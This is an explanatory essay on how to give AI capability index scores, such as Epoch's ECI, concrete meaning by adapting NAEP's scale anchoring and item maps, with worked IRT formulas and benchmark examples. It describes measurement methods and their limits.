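# Scale anchoring and item maps: giving AI capability scores a concrete meaning

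## What a capability score is and why the number needs an interpretation

An AI capability index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into one number, which lets people compare models that never took the same tests. School testing produces the same kind of number. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of what students know, has attached plain descriptions to its scores since the 1980s. It does this with scale anchoring, in which experts describe what test-takers at a given score can do, and item maps, which are charts that list short descriptions of test questions beside the scores at which students usually get them right.

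Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and the model scored a record 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves".

A reader can use Fable 5.2's score of 174 to rank it above Astra, and can compare its five-point lead with the usual pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. But a reader can't use the score alone to predict whether Fable 5.2 could take over part of an analyst's job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models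 real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 on their original scale means. They add that much research doesn't need an answer. Researchers studying trends can, for example, use a consistent scale to estimate how quickly better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given score, without describing what that score involves. A consistent scale alone is less useful to someone deciding whether to hire, buy or regulate.

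### Item response theory

Suppose 100 models each answer 1,000 questions. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) starts from a table of the results, with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for right or wrong. The percentage correct is the obvious summary, but it works for comparing models only if they all answer the same questions, since 60% on a hard test may show more ability than 80% on an easy one.

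Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, handles this by estimating two things together: how able each test-taker is and how hard each item is. An item is one scored task or question. Both estimates sit on a single scale, and a formula connects them to the results:

expected success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the test-taker's ability, D is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's slope, which psychometricians call discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the formula gives an expected success of 50%, so an item's difficulty marks that point on the scale. Expected success rises towards 100% above that point and falls towards zero below it, and the slope determines how sharply it changes. This ignores guessing, which alone gives about 25% on questions with four options.

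Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one item, so "expected success" on the ECI means the expected percentage score on that benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles on colored grids) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying that by ARC-AGI's slope gives 0.966, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. The same model's expected score on WeirdML is 59%. The first three rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last two apply the same formula to the scores of Astra and Fable 5.2.

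| ECI score | Expected on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. In the bottom rows, Fable 5.2's record lead over Astra, 174 to 169, amounts to about four percentage points on one benchmark and half a percentage point on the other, because both models score close to the maximum on these tests. We need harder tasks to describe how a model at 174 differs from one at 169.

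### Why the zero and the unit are free

Ability and difficulty enter the formula only through the gap between them. Take 100 off every ability and every difficulty, and the ARC-AGI calculation becomes 0.21 × (50 − 45.4), which is still 0.966 and still gives 72%. Or multiply every ability and difficulty by ten and divide every slope by ten: 0.021 × (1,500 − 1,454) is 0.966 again. In general, for any constants k (other than zero) and m,

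(a/k) × ((kC + m) − (kD + m)) = a(C − D)

so every version of the scale predicts exactly the same results. More data cannot help to choose between them. Somebody has to pick a zero and a unit by convention.

The zero point and unit of a capability scale are largely arbitrary, as GPT-5's scores show. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 on that scale. It scores 150 on the ECI because Epoch rescales the fitted values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If Epoch had set those two models to 0 and 1 instead, Fable 5.2's record score would have been 2.2.

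Some statements remain true after any such change. Fable 5.2 still ranks above GPT-5, and the ratio between two gaps stays the same. For example, Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the first gap is 1.2 times the second on every version of the scale. But it makes no sense to call Fable 5.2, at 174, "16% more capable" than GPT-5, at 150, because that percentage depends on where the scale starts. If we subtract 100 points from both scores, they become 74 and 50, and the advantage becomes 48%.

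### Two jobs that share the name "anchoring"

People who build scales use "anchoring" in two senses. The first is setting the scale's zero and unit, which is what Epoch AI means when it calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 its "anchor models". The second is stating what a score implies about the test-taker. *Describing NAEP Scale Score Distributions*, part of the technical documentation of the National Center for Education Statistics, uses the second sense. Its scale anchors are descriptions of the skills that students at a given level are likely to show.

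Either job can go ahead without the other. Epoch could swap its two models for a different pair tomorrow, and every score would change while nobody learned anything new about what the models can do. It could also write a paragraph about the tasks within reach at each score without moving a single number. To keep the jobs apart, it helps to call a model that sets the scale's numbers a reference model, and to reserve "scale anchoring" for the descriptive work. (Test designers also use "anchor items" for questions that two versions of a test share; "linking items" is the safer name for those.)

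Reference models give a capability score its unit, and item maps show what a model with a given score can do. Scores based on human working time attempt both. Such a score is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long skilled people need for it. The unit is then hours and minutes, and saying that a model manages one-hour tasks already describes something it can do.

### Meaning by comparison and meaning by content

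A score can get its meaning in two ways. Norm-referencing compares the test-taker with other test-takers. NCES gives the example of the percentile rank on the SAT or ACT, the American college admission tests. Criterion-referencing, the approach NAEP takes, states what the test-taker can do.

Nearly everything people say about ECI scores is norm-referenced, meaning that it compares a model with other models. These comparisons are informative. For example, Fable 5.2 scores five points higher than Astra and 24 points higher than GPT-5. At 14 points a year, a 24-point lead is about twenty months of progress, and Fable 5.2 came out fifteen months after GPT-5. Epoch likens the ECI to an IQ test because both try to capture a broad underlying ability. But while an IQ of 130 places a person in roughly the top 2% of a population, an ECI of 130, which is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, can't be converted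 to a percentile in the same way because there is no settled population of AI models.

A criterion-referenced reading of a score requires going back to the tasks. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on each benchmark. In the 2025 data behind those curves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, solved 7% of the problems in OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, and 1% of those in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a much harder collection. GPT-5, at 150, solved 87% and 25% respectively. The twenty points between these two reference models cover most of the range from failing at competition mathematics to being good at it.

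A percentage on OTIS Mock AIME means little to someone who has never seen one of its problems, which is why NAEP describes individual questions. The curves also show only averages, and individual models can be far from them. In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended reasoning switched off), GPT-4.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 all score between 136.2 and 136.5 on the ECI, but they solved 22%, 38% and 51% of the OTIS problems, respectively.

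### NAEP and the ECI in outline

NAEP exists to tell the public what students in US schools know and can do. Each student answers only some blocks of the questions, and IRT puts the results on a common scale, as NCES's *Estimation of NAEP Score Scales* explains. The published scores describe groups of students. NAEP's long-term trend assessments in reading and mathematics use separate scales from 0 to 500, each divided into five levels. NAEP staff gave each level a meaning by finding questions that students at that level would probably answer correctly but students one level down would be much less likely to. They used the 1984 assessment for reading and the 1986 assessment for mathematics.

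A new benchmark is often too easy within a few years, so no single test can track progress for long. The ECI therefore combines many benchmarks, currently 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It links them through the models they have in common. If several models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that were tested on only one of the two. A computer program then searches for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

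Ho and colleagues used least squares to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model, and the published score is the average of that range. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch switched to justify its uncertainty estimates better and to compare models directly. For example, Epoch can now estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved scores by only about a point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

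Because Epoch fits everything jointly, a model's score can change when other models' results are added. The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is not true, but they chose the assumption for simplicity and found that it predicted most benchmark scores well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example of what the general score can miss. At the time, Astra led the general index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and it scored 170 on mathematics alone. On software engineering, however, it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167, so a buyer who used the general score to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one.

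### Four approaches and what divides them

An index can make such numbers concrete in four ways. It can compare them with the scores of reference models that its readers have used. It can describe points on the scale by the tasks that test-takers at those points usually get right, as NAEP does. It can translate scores into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. Or it can place groups of people, such as domain experts, on the scale as if each group were one more test-taker. These methods are easy to combine. For example, Ho and colleagues express score differences in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" and also convert scores to time horizons, though they call the conversion fairly speculative.

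The disagreements are about what each approach assumes. Any statement that a model "can do" a task depends on a chosen success rate, and succeeding half the time differs meaningfully from succeeding four times in five. Comparisons with human completion times or human groups are informative about models only to the extent that the same tasks are hard for people and models. The units are also disputed. Epoch holds that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI, while the essay *General capability* objects that modeling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. An accurate description can also mislead if readers take a statement that a model at some score can solve a certain kind of problem to mean that it can solve every problem of that kind.

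## Describing score points by test items: the NAEP method

Until 1984, NAEP reported the percentage of students who answered each question correctly, so readers could see what students had to do but had no overall figure. NAEP then switched to scale scores, which provided that figure, but readers couldn't tell from a score of 250 what a student could do. Loomis (2018), in *Anchor Studies for Analysis of NAEP Achievement Levels*, dates NAEP's use of scale anchoring from that switch.

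NAEP's main purpose is to compare groups of students, within one year and across years, and a scale without descriptions works well for this. In *Interpreting Scales Through Scale Anchoring*, Beaton and Allen (1992) name a second purpose, telling the public what those groups know and can do. Scale anchoring serves this purpose by first using statistics to identify the questions that separate one point on the scale from the next. Subject experts then study those questions and reach a consensus on what students at or near each point know and can do.

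A student's rank can't serve that second purpose. In NCES's results for fourth-grade mathematics, the national median student scored 214 in 1990 and 242 in 2007, but was by definition at the 50th percentile both times. A reader has to look at the test questions to find out what changed.

Kolstad (2018), in *The Basis of Scale Anchoring in Item Mapping*, adds two practical advantages. NAEP can illustrate its scores with a limited set of released questions and keep the rest secret for future tests. The examples also show that the score covers a whole subject and that the released questions are only samples of it.

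### From a score to a description

For the 1992 mathematics assessment, NAEP got from scores to descriptions in five steps:

1. Choose score points at regular intervals: 200, 250, 300 and 350.
2. For each point, collect the questions that lie near it on the scale, typically within 12.5 points on either side.
3. Keep a question only if students at that point have at least a 65% chance of answering it correctly. (Multiple-choice questions need a little more, because guesses help.)
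4. Drop the question unless students at the next point down usually fail it. Their success rate must be no higher than 50%, and at least 30 percentage points below the rate at the point itself.
5. Give the surviving questions to subject experts, who work out what each one demands and then write a summary for the point.

The comparison with the next point down removes questions on which success rises only slowly with ability. Suppose 65% of students at 250 and 55% of students at 200 get a question right. The question is a fair example of what students at 250 can do, but it does little to explain how they differ from students at 200. The filter also leaves part of the test out of the descriptions. Kolstad notes that only about half of the questions in the early reading assessments qualified.

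The expert step is less mechanical. In the 2009 studies that Loomis describes, panelists first wrote a description of each question on their own. They then discussed the descriptions as a group, grouped questions with similar content, and decided whether there was enough evidence of a skill to include it in the summary. Six mathematics experts took four days to do this for twelfth grade and revise NAEP's existing descriptions.

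The numbers in the rules are conventions, and NAEP has changed them often. It required an 80% success rate for its 1984 reading scale, the first to get anchor descriptions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the method, tried the same rate for mathematics in 1986 and found that too few questions qualified at the top of the scale. According to Kolstad, ETS then chose 65%, midway between 50% and 80%, though NAEP's own page on its long-term trend scales gives 75% for mathematics. For reading in 1992, NAEP dropped the comparison with the next point down. In 1994 it stopped using round scores in reading, geography and US history, and instead described students near the 25th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Specialists still disagree about whether "can do" should mean a 50%, 65% or 80% success rate.

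ETS also changed how it worked out the success rates. At first it counted how many students answered a question correctly, among those who had scored near the point and had the question in their test. From the 2000 geography study onwards, it calculated the rates from IRT curves fitted to the whole sample.

### Where a question sits on the scale

Scale anchoring describes a few points on the scale, whereas an item map covers all of it. The map places each question at the score where students' chance of answering correctly reaches a chosen level, called the response probability (RP). At RP65, for example, that chance is 65%.

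That position follows from the IRT formula, in which C is ability, D is difficulty and a is the slope. Set expected success equal to the response probability, p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Inverting both sides and subtracting 1 gives

(1 − p)/p = exp(−a(C − D))

Taking logarithms and solving for C gives the question's place on the map:

C = D + ln(p/(1 − p))/a

At 50% the logarithm is zero, so the question's position on the scale equals its difficulty. At 65% the logarithm is 0.619, which places the question above its difficulty by 0.619 divided by its slope.

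Kolstad plots some hypothetical questions on a scale like NAEP's. His question B has a difficulty of 205 and sits at 226 at RP65, which implies a slope of about 0.0295:

205 + 0.619/0.0295 = 226

Question D has a difficulty of 235 and a slope of only about 0.0141, so it moves up by 44 points, to 279. The two questions are 30 points apart in difficulty but 53 points apart on the map.

The 30-point rule in scale anchoring excludes questions with slopes as shallow as D's. B's success rate falls from 65% at its place on the map to 30% fifty points below, so B would pass. D's falls only to 48% over the same distance, so D would fail. With anchor points 50 apart, a question that sits exactly on one of them needs a slope of at least about 0.025 to qualify.

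NAEP writes the formula slightly differently, multiplying the slope by a constant, 1.7. It also calculates on another scale and converts the results at the end. For questions on number in the 2013 fourth-grade assessment, the conversion multiplies ability by 31.90 and adds 240.98, according to Klugman's tutorial on building tests from released questions. These two constants set the unit and zero of the published scale, so an ability of 0 becomes a score of 241 and an ability of 1 becomes 273.

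### Allowing for guesses

The formula so far ignores guessing. IRT allows for it by adding a floor, c, below which expected success never falls:

expected success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Take a question with four options and a student who would have a 65% chance of solving it without any guessing. In the other 35% of cases, a random guess is right one time in four. The total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.7375

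which NAEP rounds to 74%. With five options the floor is 0.20, and the same sum gives exactly 72%. NCES's *Interpreting NAEP Mathematics Results* lists these as the current rules for item maps, with 65% for questions that students answer in their own words. Newer formats, such as matching, also use 65% unless the data show a lot of guessing.

The higher requirement cancels the advantage from guessing and leaves the question where it would otherwise have been. Klugman's code places a multiple-choice question at

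D + ln((RP − c)/(1 − RP))/(1.7a)

If RP equals c + (1 − c)p, then RP − c is (1 − c)p, and 1 − RP is (1 − c)(1 − p). The factor 1 − c cancels in the fraction, leaving ln(p/(1 − p)), as before.

The cancellation is exact only if the floor is one in four. NAEP estimates the floor separately for each question, and a tempting wrong answer can lower it by drawing weak students away from the right one. If the floor is 15%, a 74% success rate corresponds to 69% without guessing, so the question appears somewhat higher on the map than an equally hard one without answer options.

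### A published item map

NCES's item map for fourth-grade mathematics in 2007 shows 30 of the assessment's 166 questions. Five of the 30 appear below, with the scores at which NAEP's three achievement levels begin.

| Score | Question or level |
|---|---|
| 318 | Add three fractions with like denominators |
| 294 | Solve a story problem involving addition and subtraction |
| 282 | *Advanced begins* |
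| 267 | Explain how to find the perimeter of a given shape |
| 249 | *Proficient begins* |
| 230 | Subtract a three-digit number from a four-digit number |
| 214 | *Basic begins* |
| 202 | Identify appropriate unit for measuring length |

With the map, a reader can turn a change in the average score into a change in what students can do. The national average rose 27 points, from 213 in 1990 to 240 in 2007. A student at 213 is just short of the point for identifying congruent triangles, which is 217. A student at 240 is well past that point and past the subtraction problem at 230, but just short of the point for multiplying two decimal numbers, which is 243.

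NCES also prints the question behind the entry at 294. The Ben Franklin Bridge was 75 years old in 2001, and students have to choose the year in which it was 50. Among fourth-graders, 36% picked the correct answer, 1976, and 39% picked 1951, the result of subtracting 50 from 2001. The success rate was 24% among students below the Basic level, 27% at Basic, 46% at Proficient and 77% at Advanced. If we apply the 1992 anchoring rules to these groups, the question qualifies as an example of Advanced work, because the Advanced rate is above the required 74% and the Proficient rate is 31 points lower and under 50%.

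But the arithmetic in the bridge problem is easy, and a good part of its difficulty must come from a wrong answer that looks right. Kolstad lists this as a limit of item mapping. A question's difficulty can depend on which wrong options it happens to offer, and experts have to look past them to what the question demands. Readers of the map can't see this from the descriptions. "Solve a story problem involving money" is at 264, and its wording doesn't explain why it is 30 points easier than the bridge problem.

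A question can also appear at several places on the map when students can earn partial credit. In one task that Klugman lists, fourth-graders build numbers from digits to find the winners of a game. A minimal answer maps to 219, just inside Basic, and a full one to 315, far into Advanced. The writing map works the same way, with NCES placing each level of the scoring guide where students have a 65% chance of reaching that level or a higher one. The short descriptions therefore need a note of what counted as success, because "Compose numbers using place value" alone could mean nearly anything between 219 and 315.

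Readers can check some of the descriptions online. NCES's *NAEP Item Map* for 2011 links each released question to its full text, its scoring guide and samples of students' answers. The questions without links are still in use on the test, so the public can see only NAEP's one-line descriptions of them.

NCES's *The NAEP Mathematics Scale* explains that NAEP scales each content area separately and then combines the results into one scale with fixed weights. Two students may therefore both score 250, one through strength in geometry and the other through strength in algebra, and the item map lists the same questions as likely successes for both.

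### What students can do and what they should do

The achievement levels marked on the map describe what students *should* be able to do, whereas anchor descriptions report what students at a score can do, starting from data on which questions those students answered correctly. Panels of teachers, education specialists and members of the public judge how much a student ought to know to count as Basic, Proficient or Advanced. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, then adopts the score where each level begins.

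The gap between the two can be wide. According to the 2007 description, fourth-graders at the Proficient level should be able to solve real-world problems in every area of NAEP mathematics. Only 46% of them solved the one about the bridge. The description sets a target, so this result doesn't refute it, but anyone who read it as a report of what Proficient students do would be wrong about this question.

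Because the levels are judgments, the Board can move them without any change in what students know. In the 2009 science assessment, more than half of the fourth-grade questions were at or beyond the difficulty of the Advanced level, and one in six was too hard to count as within reach even at that level. After comparing the results with state and international tests, the Board lowered the starting score for Advanced in all three grades and raised those for Basic and Proficient in fourth grade. By law, the achievement levels are still provisional. According to NCES, this is because the most recent official evaluation, in 2016, found that more evidence was needed to show that they are reasonable, valid and informative.

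In practice, NAEP has mixed the two. For the 1992 reading report, it wrote anchor descriptions at the starting scores of the achievement levels, using questions from above and below each score. Loomis points out that some of the resulting descriptions relied heavily on questions from the level below. For science in 1996, the Board rejected the recommended starting scores, chose its own, and then had small panels describe what students at each level could actually do. The 1990 mathematics results had already included both kinds of statement. In *Interpretations of National Assessment of Education Progress (NAEP) Anchor Points and Achievement*, Koretz and Deibert (1993) studied how newspapers interpreted them.

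International surveys mostly limit their descriptions to what people can do. TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science in fourth and eighth grade, uses scale anchoring at scores of 400, 475, 550 and 625. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, divides its scale into bands and describes each by the questions inside it. The bands are narrow enough that a student at the bottom of one should get about half of its questions right. PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adults, also uses bands and places each task at the score where people have a 67% chance of success. Kolstad notes that an earlier American survey of adults, the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, used bands 50 points wide and a much stricter standard, an 80% chance of success.

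### Whether the descriptions hold up

Since the last step relies on judgment, a second group of experts might describe the same questions differently. The Governing Board hired ETS to test this with the geography assessment. In 2000, a panel of people who had worked on that assessment wrote descriptions for the 1994 test in grades 4, 8 and 12. In 2002, the same panel described the 2001 test for eighth grade, and a new panel separately described the same test. The new panel's members knew geography but not NAEP, and they didn't see NAEP's content framework or its achievement-level descriptions until they had finished.

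ETS staff judged the two panels' descriptions of the 2001 test to be very similar in content, although they called some of the differences "substantive". The newcomers wrote longer, more detailed descriptions, which the staff attributed mainly to their lack of experience with NAEP. The staff also found that the fit between the descriptions of the 1994 test and the official achievement levels was "remarkably tight", and that replacing questions between 1994 and 2001 had caused little or no drift. The newcomers' work is the better evidence because the first panel had helped to develop the framework and the questions, so some of its agreement with the official descriptions was to be expected.

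ETS's mathematics study tested whether the meaning of a level stays the same when the questions change. One panel for fourth grade and one for eighth described the questions from the 1992 assessment, and eight months later the same people described those from 2003. Using the same people kept differences between experts from being mistaken for differences between tests, but the panelists might have remembered what they wrote the first time. ETS staff found "strong similarities" between the years in fourth grade and "considerable similarity" in eighth. The exception was eighth-grade geometry, where the problems that students could solve at the Basic and Proficient levels were "quite different" in the two years, though about equally demanding.

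The results are encouraging, but ETS developed the method, ran both studies and judged the agreement itself. The staff who judged the mathematics results had also developed and overseen the mathematics assessment. Loomis describes the findings only in words and doesn't report how often two panels drew the same conclusion from the same question. The geography staff acknowledged that their comparisons were subjective and recommended using two panels whenever possible. Later work by ETS researchers on more formal checks includes *Statistical Procedures to Evaluate Quality of Scale Anchoring* (Haberman, Sinharay and Lee, 2011).

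Panelists who gave formal ratings in 2009 were more critical. For fourth-grade science, four panelists rated how well the anchor descriptions matched the achievement-level descriptions. At the Basic level, two said the match was weak and two said it was moderate. At each of the higher levels, three said moderate and one said strong. The study's overall result was "inconclusive". In twelfth-grade mathematics, most of the six panelists rated the match as moderate at Proficient and Advanced. NAEP ran these studies because it already suspected that the levels or their descriptions needed revision, so weaker matches were to be expected. They count more against the achievement-level descriptions than against anchoring, which exposed the mismatch as intended.

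A study of the 1992 reading levels by ACT, the testing company that had run the level-setting, came closer to a practical test. One panel worked from a statistical sorting of the questions. A question was "can do" if students at the bottom of a level had at least a 50% chance of answering it correctly, "challenging" if students reached 50% somewhere within the level, and "can't do" if they were still below 50% at its top. The other panel used only the written descriptions to sort questions into Basic, Proficient and Advanced. ACT judged the rate of agreement between the two classifications to be high. The study used achievement-level descriptions, but the same exercise would work for anchor descriptions, with people using the text to decide which questions belong at which score.

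## Item maps for AI capability indices

NAEP can describe what a score means because it has data on how students near that score did on each question. The ECI starts from one average per benchmark, so its nearest equivalent is a set of curves showing the expected score on each benchmark at a given ECI score. Epoch AI's 2025 chart has three of these curves, all for mathematics. GSM8K contains school-level word problems. OTIS Mock AIME has 45 harder problems from practice papers for an American high-school competition. According to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, students in an olympiad training program wrote the problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. FrontierMath is Epoch's own collection of expert-level problems, and its curve covers the first three tiers.

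Each benchmark is useful over a different part of the scale, as a few of the results behind the curves show.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 139 | – | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

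The newest model in the data is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the benchmarks are now too easy for the top models. GPT-4 solved nearly all of GSM8K in 2023. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has archived its benchmark of real AIME exams because the top models are now close to perfect on it. The news site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's fourth tier, which is harder than the three on the chart. The three curves still show what 130 and 150 meant, but they show little about what 174 means. Epoch AI's current chart has a curve for every benchmark in the index, drawn over the actual results, so readers can see how far individual models fall from the curve.

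### How well a score predicts a result

Models' actual scores on a benchmark often fall far from the score expected at their ECI. In the 2025 data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 133.6 and solved 9% of the OTIS problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking has an ECI less than two points higher, at 135.4, and solved 58%.

That pair is an extreme case, but OTIS scores vary widely among models with similar ECIs throughout the middle of the scale. Eight entries in the table have an ECI between 138 and 139 and a result on OTIS. (Epoch lists some models several times, at different reasoning settings.) Their scores run from 36% to 73%, or from 16 to 33 of the 45 problems. Luck can't explain much of this spread, because a model with an even chance on each problem and one try at each would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The comparison also favors the ECI, because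 Epoch had already used these OTIS results to estimate the models' ECI scores.

Much of the scatter has a pattern. The three lowest of the eight are Claude models running without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning helps much more with competition mathematics than with the average benchmark. When Claude Opus 4.1 had a budget for reasoning, its ECI rose by only two points, from 138.6 to 140.6, while its OTIS score rose from 40% to 69%. Among models with lower ECIs, specialization can also produce large differences. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, and Falcon-40B, a much larger general one, both have an ECI of 104, but Qwen solved 66% of GSM8K and Falcon solved 25%. Epoch warns that specialized models can be much better in their own field than their ECI suggests, and that developers can tune a model to a benchmark. The scores alone don't show which of these explains the gap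 between Qwen and Falcon.

The shaded bands on the 2025 chart are 90% confidence intervals for the *average* score of models at a given ECI, and Epoch notes that individual models may land outside them. Predicting one model's score requires a wider band. The eight OTIS scores have a mean of 51% and a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so it would be fair to say that a model with an ECI of 138.5 usually solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the OTIS problems.

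Epoch could now publish bands of that kind. Its new Bayesian method estimates how widely results scatter on each benchmark. Epoch AI gives the formula as

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's own noise level. With σ at 0.1, the center of Epoch's starting assumptions, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 6 points at 90%.

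### Why this is a map of benchmarks and not of items

Even if the prediction were perfect, and every model at a certain ECI solved exactly 65% of the OTIS problems, or about 29 of the 45, a reader wouldn't know which ones. A model might have a 65% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve the same 29 and never the other 16. Asking again after a failure is worthwhile only in the first case.

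Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about real results in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They point out that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on AIME problems, but nobody can use this figure to estimate its chance of solving any particular problem.

Averages also hide how sharply success depends on ability. An imaginary benchmark might have equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, at difficulties of 130, 140 and 150, each with a steep slope of 0.4. The IRT formula gives a model with an ability of 140 a 98% chance on the easy problems, 50% on the medium ones and 2% on the hard ones, for an average of 50%. For a model at 150, the average is 83%. A single curve through those two averages has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of only about 0.16. A benchmark map would therefore have one entry, for a test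 on which scores rise gradually, while an item map would have three, each marking a fairly sudden change in what models can do. Epoch interprets a benchmark's slope as a sign of how widely its problems vary in difficulty.

Epoch AI came closer to an item map when it sorted mathematics competition problems by difficulty rating and measured models' success at each level. In that 2025 data, publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or below, and GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 or 7. GPT-5 solved every problem at that level at least once in four runs, so its failures there reflected inconsistency rather than an inability to solve particular problems. The public version of Google's Deep Think failed all ten attempts at each of two harder problems, rated 8 and 9, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

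These results would be useful entries on an item map, but they have no position on the ECI scale, and a difficulty rating does not describe what a solver has to do.

### What a true item map would need

An item map requires a table with a result for every model on every item. Part of that table exists, since Epoch runs many evaluations itself and has a log viewer for its OTIS runs. But the index also uses scores from developers' reports, which usually give only averages.

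Unlike students, AI models can attempt the same problem many times without remembering it, so a tester can measure a model's success rate on a single item directly. But there are too few models to use NAEP's original method of counting correct answers near each score. In Epoch's 2025 table, only four entries are within five points of 150, and two of those are GPT-5 at different settings. Even with 20 models near each of two neighboring score points and one attempt per model, the difference between the two groups' success rates would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and NAEP's rule requires a difference of 30. An AI item map would therefore have to follow NAEP's later practice and fit a curve to each item using models from the whole scale.

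NAEP's selection rules are easy to apply once item curves are available. Without them, we can try the rules on the two whole benchmarks in Epoch's worked example, using score points ten ECI points apart. ARC-AGI's expected score is 72% at 150 and 25% at 140, so it meets the 65% requirement at 150, stays under 50% at the point below, and has a gap of 47 percentage points. It therefore qualifies as an example of what models at 150 can do. WeirdML doesn't qualify at any point. Its expected score at 150 is 59%, which is too low to illustrate 150 and too high for it to illustrate 160. With this spacing, an item needs a slope of about 0.12, and WeirdML's is 0.08. WeirdML may still contain individual tasks with curves steep enough to pass, which is a good reason to apply the rules to items rather than whole benchmarks.

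Experts would then study the surviving items at each point and describe what the items require, ideally before seeing which models solved them. The published map would need some complete examples, with the scoring rules and a few answers, as NAEP provides for its released questions. It would also have to state the tools, reasoning budget and number of attempts allowed. Students take NAEP under one set of rules, but Claude Opus 4.1 solved 40% or 69% of the same OTIS problems depending on a setting.

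An entry could be as simple as winning a video game. Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. In *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 169, won 98% of its runs at base difficulty and 17% at the hardest setting. A map could therefore place "win Slay the Spire at base difficulty" somewhere below 169 and "win it at the hardest difficulty" above. Only two of the models Epoch tested won more than a handful of runs at the hardest setting, so the harder task is one of the rarer entries that would still separate the leading models.

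### Leaked, flawed and exhausted items

When NAEP publishes example questions, it can replace them with new ones. Publishing is a bigger problem for AI tests, because anything published may end up in the next model's training data. Zhou and colleagues see signs of this in SAT questions. GPT-4o answered 98.3% correctly, which they attribute to the material's familiarity. An item map would place such questions too low on the scale, because models would answer them from memory.

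One remedy is to keep the real items secret and publish near-copies. Another is to compare results on an old item with results on a new one. Models know a good deal about Slay the Spire because it came out almost a decade ago, so Epoch also tested them on its 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's hardest setting, so the two win rates aren't directly comparable, but the result makes it unlikely that Astra succeeded on the original through memory alone.

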